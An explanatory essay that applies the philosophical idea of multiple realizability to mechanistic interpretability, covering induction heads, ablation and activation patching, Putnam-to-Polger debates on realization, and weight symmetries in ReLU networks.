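# Multiple realizability in neural networks: why one behaviour can arise from several different internal mechanisms

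## How researchers look for the mechanism behind a network's behaviour

A neural network is a program that learns its abilities through training instead of having a programmer write them in. Two networks can therefore give the same answers to the same questions and still use different internal mechanisms. Philosophers, who first discussed this idea for minds and brains, call it multiple realizability. It now matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because researchers usually study one network at a time and would like their findings to hold for others.

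A behaviour is a pattern in a network's outputs for a stated set of inputs, measured by a stated metric, such as adding two-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. A mechanism is the set of internal parts, and the steps they carry out, that produce the behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take this notion of mechanism from the philosophy of science and point out that someone who knows which parts are responsible for a behaviour also knows where to intervene to change it.

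### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score called a logit for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

A network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. The model computes activations from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps to improve the model's predictions. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Changing only the seed will produce different final weights, but may or may not produce a different mechanism.

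The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token at that position. Each layer in turn then adds its result to the vector (GPT-3 had 96 layers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. One layer can "write" information into some directions of the vector, and a much later layer can "read" it from the same directions, because the information stays there unless a layer in between cancels it out.

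Each layer normally has an attention part and a second part, the MLP, which processes every position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and these heads are what moves information from one position to another. For each position, a head spreads its attention over that position and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to one. It then copies over a mixture of what it finds there. In symbols, with x_j for the residual stream at position j and A_ij for the share of attention that position i gives to position j:

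output of the head at position i = W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies. Two other matrices determine the shares A_ij. One turns position i into a "query" and the other turns position j into a "key", and the better the two match, the larger the share. Researchers can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it copies from there.

### Three levels of description

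The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain how an information-processing system works. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds nine, or it might add in binary. At the implementation level, one machine uses gears and another uses silicon.

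The same distinction applies to a language model. The claim that it completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, then selects a matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that certain neurons encode the subject's number is about implementation.

Two systems can match at one level of description and differ at a lower one. Two cash registers that always print the same total may use different algorithms, and even if they use the same algorithm, they may have no parts in common. A claim that two networks have "the same mechanism" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level. Tests of behaviour alone can only show whether the networks match at the top level, that of inputs and outputs.

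The bottom level is especially difficult in neural networks because nobody knows exactly what the parts are. Attention heads and neurons are the obvious candidates, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that both often respond to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network, and think the best division depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. Still, some heads have a fairly clear function, and the best known of these is the induction head.

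### A worked circuit: the induction head

When a prompt has the form "A B … A", where the letters stand for any two tokens, B is a good guess for the next token. For example, "sat" is a good guess after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers make this guess with two attention heads in different layers.

1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of B now holds two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
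2. At the final A, a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the notes that the first head left, so they describe each position's predecessor and not its own token. The position of B matches, and the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the final position, which raises B's logit.

In its simplest form, the attention score from position i to position j is

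score(i, j) = t_iᵀ W t_(j−1)

where t_i encodes the token at position i, and W is a matrix that gives a high value when the two tokens are the same. All the work of the previous-token head is in that "j−1". No step depends on what the tokens mean, as *What Survives the Reset* (2026) notes in a recent walk through the same circuit, so the procedure works on gibberish.

An induction head, which continues the sequence A B … A with B, takes two layers, at least in a standard transformer. A first-layer head can compare only the contents of two positions, and B's position does not yet contain any information about A. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained about the smallest model that could do this, with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, and worked out the procedure from its weights. The first layer's matrices made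 each position attend to the one before it. The second layer's made the final item attend to the position that had picked up a matching item. In a simplified version of the model, three parameters were enough to form the induction head. When the researchers trained just those three, it appeared only slightly sooner than in full training.

The weights of large models are harder to interpret directly, so researchers identify induction heads in these models by what they do. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, feed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Heads do this to varying degrees, so researchers have to choose a threshold. *What Survives the Reset* counts a head as an induction head if,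 in the repeated half, an average of more than 0.3 of its attention goes to the correct position.

The previous-token head, the induction head and the link between them form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers who present a circuit don't usually claim to have found the smallest one. The two-head description can also be incomplete. In a correction to their analysis, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in their model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

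### Ablation: remove a part and see what breaks

An explanation of a circuit might fit everything a researcher observes and still be wrong about what causes the output. The simplest test is ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

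In a prompt of the form "A B … A", ablating the induction head should lower B's logit, because nothing copies B forward any more. Ablating the previous-token head should also lower it, because the induction head, though intact, has keys that no longer encode which token came before. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In their small models, ablating induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, the ability to adapt to material in the prompt without changing the weights.

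The result of an ablation can depend heavily on the procedure. In many of those ablations, which were "pattern-preserving", the researchers recorded where every head attended in a normal run, then removed one head while holding all the attention patterns at their recorded values. If the previous-token head is removed this way, the induction head still attends to B because its pattern is frozen. The previous-token head would look unimportant, although the circuit cannot work without it. A full ablation, which lets the removal change later heads' attention patterns, would reveal its role.

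Blocking part of what an attention head does, instead of removing the whole head, can show which part of its activity matters. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports an experiment on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, in which blocking only the induction-style attention of 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads entirely. This is decent evidence that the heads matter because of where they attend.

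Researchers can also replace a real component with an idealised one. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in a replication published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He measured how much of the damage from ablating a head could be repaired by an idealised version of the head's attention. The idealised version repaired 99% of the damage for the previous-token head and about 65% for the induction head, rising to about 75% when it could also match two tokens in a row. The three-step account therefore explains nearly all of the previous-token head's contribution but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

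### Activation patching: swap in a value from another prompt

Ablation shows that a model relied on a component but reveals little about what the component contributed, because it removes the component's whole output at once. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces a chosen activation with the saved one. If the output moves towards the first prompt's output, the activation carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer.

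To test the induction circuit, researchers can use "A B … A" as the clean prompt and "C B … A" as the corrupted one. In the corrupted prompt, B follows C, so the induction head finds no match for the final A and nothing in particular favours B as the next token. Researchers can then insert the previous-token head's output at B from the clean run into the corrupted run. This restores the information that A preceded B, so the induction head finds a match and B's logit should rise. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse, inserting the corrupted output into the clean run. The information at B is now that C preceded it, so the match fails and B's logit should fall, which would show that the component was *necessary* to maintain the behaviour.

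The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Suppose the corrupted prompt had been "A D … A". The previous-token head would write the same information, "preceded by A", at the second token of both prompts, so patching its output there would change nothing. Patching the induction head's output at the final position would still change the prediction from D to B. Both results are correct, because this pair of prompts varies the token to copy but not the cue for finding it.

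Denoising and noising can also give different results. If the corrupted prompt changes every token, to "C D … E", restoring the previous-token head's output is no longer enough, because the final token is now E and matches nothing. Denoising would therefore miss the head, although noising would detect it. The reverse happens when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. Corrupting one leaves the other working, so noising detects neither, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

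Researchers measure these effects in several ways. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses the probability of the right answer on the corrupted prompt with the transplant, minus the probability without it. In one of its examples, the clean prompt lists antonyms (hot and cold, big and small) and then gives "clean", while the corrupted prompt pairs the same second words with unrelated first ones. A head scores high if its transplanted output makes the model much more likely to answer "dirty" despite the unrelated pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to compare the logits of the right and wrong answers, because the same internal change can shift a probability a lot or barely at all, depending on its starting value.

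Patching experiments also need controls, because almost any transplanted activation has some effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch as two controls, one using activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and the other patching an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. The original patch is evidence for the circuit only if its effect is larger than that of both controls. Even then, the evidence covers only one model on the prompts that the researchers tried.

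### From one model to the next

Induction heads can work in a second way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. The earlier head attends from the final A back to the first A and fetches that token's *position*, instead of labelling B with its predecessor. The later head shifts the position forward by one, attends to the token there, which is B, and copies it.

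Both versions complete "A B … A" with B, and both induction heads pass the test on repeated random tokens. In Marr's terms, they perform the same computation by different algorithms. The experiments above would still give different results for the two versions. Ablating the previous-token head severely impairs the first version but should not affect the second. The models that Olsson and colleagues themselves trained could not have used the second version, because those models keep positional information out of the residual stream.

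Architecture explains the difference in that case, but two models with identical architectures might also differ simply because they started from different seeds. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models once, so their results cannot show how much a new seed would change. Muşat and colleagues prove a result about how the weights of their simplified model develop, but the proof assumes that every weight starts at zero, so it does not cover random starts.

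Suppose a researcher removes two attention heads from a model and its ability to continue repeated text collapses. A second model continues the same text as well as the first did before the removal. The experiment doesn't show whether the second model uses the same mechanism, because the researcher tested only the first.

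## What multiple realizability means and when a case is genuine

If the second model continues repeated text by different internal steps, the behaviour has two realizers, meaning two mechanisms that each produce it in a particular system. But any two networks differ in some way, as do any two brains, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which differences make two realizers distinct.

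### "Could be" and "is"

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a cognitive kind multiply realizable if it has, "actually or possibly", more than one "relevantly different" physical realizer. A kind is a category that a science uses in its explanations. The encyclopedia's example is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on a very different structure, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Water, by contrast, is not multiply realizable, because all water is H2O.

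Memory *is* multiply realized if two relevantly different realizers of it exist. The claim that it *could be* is weaker. A silicon implant might one day store someone's memories, but that possibility doesn't show that any two memories today work differently. Similarly, if an engineer set a transformer's weights by hand so that it continued repeated text using an unusual mechanism, that would prove the behaviour multiply realizable. It wouldn't show that training ever produces that mechanism, which is what matters for judging whether a finding about one trained model will hold for the next.

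According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability*, metaphysicians have mostly cared about possible cases, while philosophers who start from the brain sciences look for actual ones. Philosophers also differ over where to look for the different realizers, which might belong to two species, two people, or one person before and after a brain injury. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have several realizers even in one person at a single moment.

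### Putnam's argument against the identity theory

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes in the same sense that water is H2O. On this theory, pain might turn out to be the firing of certain nerve fibres. Hilary Putnam argued against this "identity theory" in 1967, in a paper he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). The argument has three premises.

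1. If pain is a brain state, then some physical-chemical state occurs in a creature's brain whenever the creature is in pain, and at no other time.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain, and so perhaps can creatures on other planets.
3. It is very unlikely that brains so different all share one such state.

So pain is probably not a brain state. The first premise follows from the meaning of identity, because if two things are identical, neither can occur without the other. The argument includes extraterrestrials because the identity theory is supposed to be a law of nature, and a law has to cover creatures that could exist as well as those that do.

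The argument then depends on the third premise, which is a judgement of probability, and Putnam admits that some evidence counts against it. Octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately, from different kinds of cells, but Putnam considers the resulting structures virtually identical. Perhaps evolution also produces the same physical basis for pain everywhere. Putnam calls this an ambitious hypothesis and adds that the identity theorist needs it to hold for every psychological state, so the theory fails if even hunger alone has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals.

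An identity theorist could reply that hunger is the state "M or O", where M is the mammal's brain state and O is the octopus's. Putnam dismisses this reply as ad hoc.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, meaning a state defined by how it relates to a creature's inputs, outputs and other internal states. A table can describe these relations by giving the probability of each next state and each action for every combination of internal state and sensory input. Two creatures with the same table have the same functional organisation, whatever their bodies are made of. Philosophers call this view functionalism. Putnam supports it by arguing that when two systems behave alike, that is some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. This argument also applies well to neural networks.

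### Block and Fodor's additions

*What Psychological States are Not* (Block and Fodor, 1972) gives three kinds of evidence for Putnam's third premise.

- Brains are flexible. After an early injury, for example, a right-handed person may develop language in the right hemisphere instead of the left.
- Unrelated species often evolve similar behaviour because they face similar problems, and their physiology may be quite different underneath. If this happens with behaviour, it may happen with psychological states.
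- For any link between a psychological state and a brain state, someone could probably build a machine that shared the psychology and lacked the brain state.

The arguments for multiple realizability vary in strength. Doctors do observe the brain reorganising itself, but patients usually perform worse afterwards, so the function may not be quite the same. The argument about species is an analogy. The argument about machines was a guess in 1972, and it assumes that a machine could have psychological states.

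Block and Fodor also give better reasons than Putnam did for rejecting the "M or O" reply. There may be no separate list of physical states for each psychological state, since almost any physical state could realize almost any psychological one in some system. Even if there were such a list, the link between the listed states and the psychological state might be accidental rather than lawlike. And the same physical state can realize different psychological states at different times. If it appears on both the list for hunger and the list for fear, any creature in that state would have to be hungry and afraid at once. Interpretability researchers face a version of this last problem, because an attention head may do one job on some prompts and another on others.

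Block and Fodor argue against identifying psychological states with brain states, but most of their paper argues against identifying them with the states in Putnam's table. Putnam eventually agreed, and by 1988 he was arguing that two systems could share a mental state while running different computations. This later version is closer to what happens in neural networks. The classic examples involve one program on two kinds of hardware, but two transformers can run on identical chips and still compute their answers differently.

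### Fodor's argument about the special sciences

Fodor extended the argument from psychology to every science other than physics. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, begins with what it would take to reduce such a science to physics. Suppose that economics or psychology contains a law that every event of kind S₁ brings about an event of kind S₂:

S₁x → S₂x

To reduce this law to physics, someone has to find two physical kinds, P₁ and P₂, and show that three further statements are laws:

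S₁x ⇌ P₁x

S₂x ⇌ P₂x

P₁x → P₂x

The two with double arrows are "bridge laws", which match each economic or psychological kind with a physical one. The original law then follows, because an S₁ event is a P₁ event, a P₁ event causes a P₂ event by physical law, and a P₂ event is an S₂ event.

Fodor doubts that the bridge laws exist. The example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If it is true, it covers every exchange of money, whether people pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signed cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but physically these events have almost nothing in common. The physical side of the bridge law would have to be a long list joined by "or", and two things would be wrong with it. Such a list is not a kind that appears in any law of physics. It would also have to include every form of money that anyone could ever invent, because laws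 cover possible cases too. (Jaegwon Kim later used jade, a name for two different minerals, to argue that so mixed a category cannot support laws at all, and Fodor replied in 1997.)

Fodor concludes that economics does not reduce to physics, and thinks psychology probably does not reduce to neurology for the same reason. His conclusion is compatible with "token physicalism", the view that every individual event is a physical event. A token is one occurrence and a type is a category of occurrences, so the string "1 1 2" contains three tokens of two types. Fodor accepts that each token of paying or remembering is physical, but he denies that economic types match physical types and doubts that psychological types match neurological ones.

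Fodor describes these as strong reasons rather than a proof, since the bridge laws could still turn out to exist. David Lewis had already suggested that identity theorists could do without general laws by restricting each identity to one kind of creature. Pain could then be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs without contradiction. Science already has restricted identities like this. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, but a vacuum can have a temperature and contains no molecules. Claims about neural networks can be restricted in the same way. "Induction heads depend on a previous-token head" is false in general if some models use a different algorithm, but it may be true of all models that keep positional information out of the residual stream.

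### Coarse minds and finely described brains

All these arguments assume that octopuses and humans share a psychological state but differ in their brains. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that this impression comes from describing psychological states and brains at different grains, or levels of detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that philosophers call two creatures "hungry" because their behaviour is loosely similar, but treat any small difference in anatomy as a different kind of brain state. If both are described at the same grain, mental and neural kinds match again, and the creatures either share a broad type of hunger and a broad type of brain state or differ in both.

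Whether a case counts as multiple realization can depend on how finely function and structure are described, as the octopus eye shows. Putnam thought it virtually identical to a mammal's eye. Mark Couch (2004) compared octopus eyes with those of primates and found different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing. The two also respond to different light and at different speeds. They therefore share a function and a structure when both are described coarsely, and differ in both when both are described finely. They have one function with two structures only if the function is described coarsely and the structure finely.

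Everything counts as the same if it is described coarsely enough. Block and Fodor credit Putnam with the extreme case. If an observer counts nothing as a change of state, every object realizes the same machine, which has only one state.

Bechtel and Mundale support their view with the practice of neuroscience. Researchers successfully study vision in macaques to learn about vision in humans, which they argue would be strange if every species had its own way of seeing. Ken Aizawa replied in 2009 that multiple realization does not rule out comparing brains across species, and that Bechtel and Mundale misdescribe how brain-mapping studies use psychology. Carrie Figdor pointed to research on "degeneracy", in which neuroscientists report that different structures perform the same function. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, add that Bechtel and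 Mundale's strategy looks plausible only while all the examples are animals. To say that an artificial network and a human share a "brain area", one has to define the area purely by what it does. That makes the area multiply realizable, in neurons or in silicon, so defending the identity theory this way means adopting its opponents' view.

I think the point about grain withstands these replies better than the conclusion Bechtel and Mundale drew from it.

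It is also unclear what would make a description of a mind and a description of a brain equally fine-grained, since the two have no unit in common.

This problem is sharper in neural networks. Two networks that each add two-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time behave the same if the metric is accuracy. But they may fail on different sums, in which case they behave differently if the metric is the exact answer to every question. Whether their mechanisms match also depends on the level of detail. Any two separately trained networks differ in their individual weights, but at the coarsest level all transformers move information between positions and add up the results. A researcher can therefore find multiple realization by describing the behaviour coarsely and the mechanism finely, or avoid it by doing the opposite. To prevent this, researchers have to fix both levels of detail before they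 compare networks, and choose them for a reason, such as which interventions they want to predict.

### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews to make a different objection in 2000. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not two realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. Shapiro holds that the same is true of steel and aluminium corkscrews, because both metals are rigid enough and rigidity is the only property of the metal that matters for removing corks.

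The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a dilemma about two devices that seem to do the same thing in really different ways. If the devices do not differ in the properties that matter to the function, there is only one realization, as with the two colours. If they do differ in those properties, they are different kinds of thing, and little of interest will be true of both. A spring trap and a pot of glue both catch mice, but about the only law that covers them is "mousetraps can catch mice", the kind of law Shapiro calls "numbingly dull".

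Aizawa's reply, from 2013, is that differences can compensate for one another. The electrical resistance of a wire gives a simple illustration:

R = ρL / A

Here ρ depends on the material, L is the wire's length and A is its cross-sectional area. If one wire is twice as long as another of the same material and has twice the cross-sectional area, the two have the same resistance. The wires differ in length and thickness, which both affect resistance, yet every law about resistance applies to both wires. So two things can differ in the properties that matter and still share more than a dull law. Carl Gillett objected on other grounds. He argued that Shapiro looks for the function and its realizer in the same object, whereas scientists usually explain what a whole does by the different properties of its parts.

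Aizawa's reply seems to leave room for cases that neither half of the dilemma covers. It does not show that there are many such cases, and we still have to work out case by case how much each pair of realizers has in common.

### Polger and Shapiro's four conditions

Shapiro later accepted that multiple realization sometimes occurs, and worked out with Thomas Polger what a genuine case requires. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), compare two ways of classifying things, S1 and S2. For minds, S1 would usually be psychology and S2 neuroscience. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of some kind if they meet four conditions:

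1. S1 puts the As and Bs in the same kind.
2. S2 puts them in different kinds.
3. The factors that separate them in S2 are among the factors that group them together in S1.
4. The relevant difference between them in S2 is distinct from the variation that S1 already allows within the kind.

Under the third condition, the same factors must explain both why two things are grouped together and why they are classified differently, which can look contradictory. For example, a waiter's corkscrew pulls the cork with a single hinged lever, and a double-lever corkscrew pulls it with two arms. Both count as corkscrews because their levers remove the cork, but a mechanic would put them in different categories because those levers differ. This pair meets all four conditions.

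Two waiter's corkscrews that differ only in handle colour, by contrast, fail the third condition, because colour does not help to remove corks. If the handles differ slightly in length, the pair meets the third condition, since length affects leverage. It fails the fourth because corkscrews of one kind always vary a little in length. Similarly, a watch that runs slightly slow is the same kind of watch as one that runs slightly fast.

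Polger and Shapiro use these conditions to argue that multiple realization of mental states is much rarer than Putnam and Fodor supposed. One of their cases, in *Bird Brains* (2017), is hearing in birds. Mammals process sound in the neocortex, which has layers. Birds have no neocortex and instead use a structure whose cells form ball-like clusters. Polger and Shapiro grant for the sake of argument that birds and mammals hear in the same way psychologically. They then cite the neuroscientist Harvey Karten, who found that the cells involved are very similar in the two groups and connect to each other in nearly the same pattern. If Karten is right, layers and clusters are two arrangements of one circuit, and the difference in anatomy does not show multiple realization. Similarly, if one transformer has its induction head in layer 5 and another has it in layer 9, both may still use the same mechanism.

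They also discuss ferrets in which experimenters redirected the nerves from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, but two findings count against treating this as the same vision with a new realizer. The rewired ferrets did worse than normal ones on visual tests, so their vision was not quite the same. The rewired region had also developed some of the structure of normal visual cortex, so the realizer was not entirely different. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, the closer the rewired cells came to the normal structure, the closer the ferrets came to normal vision, which strengthens the argument.

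When the realizers are clearly different, Polger and Shapiro often split the psychological kind instead. Sea slugs, mice and humans all have memory, but on this view "memory" covers several distinct capacities, each with its own type of realizer. Critics fairly object that if a difference in realizers is always a reason to split the kind, no case of multiple realization could survive. Aizawa and Gillett argued in 2011 that scientists sometimes split a kind after such a discovery and sometimes keep it, depending on which choice suits their theories. Polger and Shapiro don't split the kind in every case, since they accept camera eyes, such as those of humans, and the compound eyes of insects as a genuine example of multiple realization.

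In 2012, the same two philosophers had used an earlier version of the conditions to reject that verdict on eyes. They argued that the two kinds of eye do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, and do different things when described finely. By 2016 the conditions had changed only slightly. The difference between realizers now had to be *distinct* from the variation within the kind, rather than *greater* than it. Since the philosophers who devised the conditions reached opposite answers about a well-studied organ, the conditions are a useful guide to what to argue about, but they don't decide a case automatically.

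Functionalists and other critics have raised more objections to Polger and Shapiro's position. Aizawa (2022), in *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, rejects their account of realization itself and concludes that their arguments do not undermine current versions of the view that minds do not reduce to brains. Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks they rely too much on examples such as corkscrews and too little on biology, where organisms often maintain a function while the underlying parts change. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's reviewer of *The Multiple Realization Book* likewise asks whether a test that fits artefacts well may suit natural systems badly. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the conditions plausible but worries that they make identity too easy to establish. Polger and Shapiro suggest that a thinking machine might not differ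 relevantly from a brain. The reviewer answers that if silicon circuits and neurons count as relevantly alike, the kind they share is so abstract that one might as well call it multiply realized.

The objection most relevant to neural networks came from Danny Booth and Mark Couch, who asked where the classifications come from. Polger and Shapiro take them from working scientists, and reply that scientific classifications, though fallible, are the best evidence available about which kinds exist. That answer is reasonable for neuroscience, which has had a century to sort cells and brain areas into types. Interpretability has no such catalogue of a network's parts, let alone its kinds of mechanism, so there is no settled S2 for the second condition.

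### Why the implementation still matters

McGrath and Russin argue that even if one mind can run on many kinds of hardware, it does not follow that psychologists can ignore the brain as a programmer can ignore the chip. They argue that this inference confuses two kinds of autonomy. Psychology has *ontological* autonomy if its kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state, and *methodological* autonomy if psychologists can and must study the mind without studying the brain. Multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy, given plausible assumptions such as Fodor's about long lists of physical states, but it does not determine how to discover psychological kinds.

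McGrath and Russin illustrate this with chess. People play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand and on computers, so a pawn can be many kinds of physical object. Someone who knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of, but an observer who doesn't know them has to work them out by watching games. If the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, that is a good clue that they all move in the same way. The clue might be missing when people play with coconuts, but it is still useful where it exists. Cognitive scientists are in the observer's position because they don't know the rules of the mind and have to work them out.

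Both sides have used the mistaken inference. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already studied, and so had little to teach psychology. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can be informative. If a language model uses syntactic structure, studying its internals might show which operations it uses and whether they had to be built in. Bechtel and Mundale argued that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and since it plainly is relevant, mental states are not multiply realized. They have good evidence that neuroscience is relevant, but their first premise is false, so the conclusion does not follow.

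McGrath and Russin show that details of implementation *can* help psychology, but leave open whether psychology could do without them. For interpretability, the possibility of other mechanisms is no reason to stop studying the mechanisms inside a particular network. A researcher who finds the induction circuit in one model has learned one way a transformer can continue repeated text, and knows what to look for in the next model, even if it turns out not to be there.

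### Three questions to ask about networks

Polger and Shapiro's conditions boil down to three questions that one can put to any pair of networks.

1. Is the behaviour really one behaviour?
2. Are the mechanisms really different, beyond the variation one would expect between any two trained networks?
3. Does the difference bear on how the networks produce the behaviour?

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, borrow a test case from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. Two clocks look identical from the outside, but one is digital inside and the other is analog. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other is digital too. Kodner and colleagues use the example to argue that a language model doesn't have to work like a human mind just because it produces similar sentences. To make the example concrete, suppose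 the digital clock has a quartz crystal, a circuit that counts the crystal's vibrations and a small motor that turns the hands. The analog clock has a spring, a swinging balance wheel and a train of gears.

Whether the clocks share a behaviour depends on the inputs and the metric. If the behaviour is showing the time to the nearest minute over one afternoon, they probably do. Over a month, the mechanical clock might drift by several minutes and the quartz clock by a few seconds, so they would no longer behave alike. Kodner and colleagues also retell an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, in which two students get the same mark in an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. A second exam under stricter supervision would tell them apart. Similarly, two networks may match on one set of prompts but not on a wider set, in which case their behaviours differed all along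 and the first set was too narrow to show it.

Polger and Shapiro set a stricter standard here than interpretability researchers usually need. They insist that two creatures can behave identically without sharing a psychological function, so matching behaviour would not show that an octopus and a human both feel pain. But a researcher studying how a network adds numbers can treat the behaviour itself as the thing to explain. Matching outputs are then enough to answer yes to the first question, as long as the researcher has stated the inputs and the metric.

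Whether the quartz and mechanical clocks share a mechanism depends on the level of detail. Both contain something that oscillates at a steady rate and something that converts the oscillations into movements of the hands, so at that level they have the same mechanism. In more detail, the quartz clock has a circuit that counts electrical pulses and the mechanical clock has gears that reduce the motion of a wheel, and most people would call these different mechanisms. Two mechanical clocks whose springs differ slightly in stiffness would not count as having different mechanisms at either level. The two versions of the induction head, one relying on labels and the other on positions, differ in much the way that the quartz and mechanical clocks do.

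The third question rules out differences that play no part in producing the behaviour. If one clock has a brass case and the other a plastic one, neither case helps to keep time. The crystal and the balance wheel do, and one can check this by interfering with them. The quartz clock stops, for example, when its crystal is stopped. In a network, the equivalent check is ablation or patching. If two models differ in some component, and disabling it changes the behaviour in the model that has it, the difference matters to how that model produces the behaviour. If nothing changes, the component may play no part in the behaviour, or another part of the model may be compensating for its loss.

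## Equivalent weights, biological degeneracy and rival explanations of one network

Any two separately trained networks differ in almost all of their weights, so different weights alone cannot show that a behaviour has two realizers. Some changes to the weights leave the computation unchanged. Other differences are real but may only be differences of degree, which biologists have long studied in animals under the name degeneracy. A researcher can also have two rival explanations of a single network that may contain only one mechanism. People often confuse these three situations with multiple realizability, although each calls for different evidence.

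### Different weights, same computation

Many networks use neurons that apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Two such neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number x:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0, so y is 3. If x is −3, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, so y is 3 again.

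This network has four weights. The two leading into the neurons are 1 and −1, and the two leading out are both 1. Swapping the neurons along with their connections changes the weights leading in to −1 and 1, but the network still adds up the same two terms. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, or more than 10¹⁵⁷ for 100 neurons.

The engineer can also rescale the weights. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z), so doubling the weight into the first neuron and halving the weight out of it makes no difference to the output:

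y = ½ ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x)

This is like converting the prices in a spreadsheet from pounds to pence and then dividing the total by 100. Since c can be any positive number, infinitely many sets of weights carry out the same computation.

Changes like these, which reorder or rescale a network's parts without altering what any step contributes, are called weight symmetries. Attention heads have them too. What a head copies depends only on the product W_O W_V, and multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by that matrix's inverse leaves the product unchanged.

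Weight symmetries can mislead a researcher who compares networks neuron by neuron. When x is 3, the first neuron outputs 3 in the original network and 6 in the rescaled one, but the network's output is the same because the next weight is half as large. Once the researcher has matched the neurons, ablating one in either network has the same effect as ablating its counterpart in the other. The two networks therefore have the same mechanism and count as one realizer of the behaviour.

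Two networks that compute the same function with different weights may learn different things if training continues. In ordinary gradient descent, the size of the update to a neuron's incoming weight depends on its outgoing weight, and vice versa. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing weight therefore halves the next update to the incoming weight and doubles the next update to the outgoing weight.

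Compare a network that does work differently:

y = 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(10 − x) − 10

For x = 3 this gives 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 + 13 − 10 = 3. This network computes the absolute value correctly for every x up to 10, but no reordering or rescaling turns the first network into this one. They also respond differently to ablation. Disabling either neuron in the first network makes the answer wrong only for positive numbers or only for negative ones, while disabling the second neuron here makes it wrong for every x below 10.

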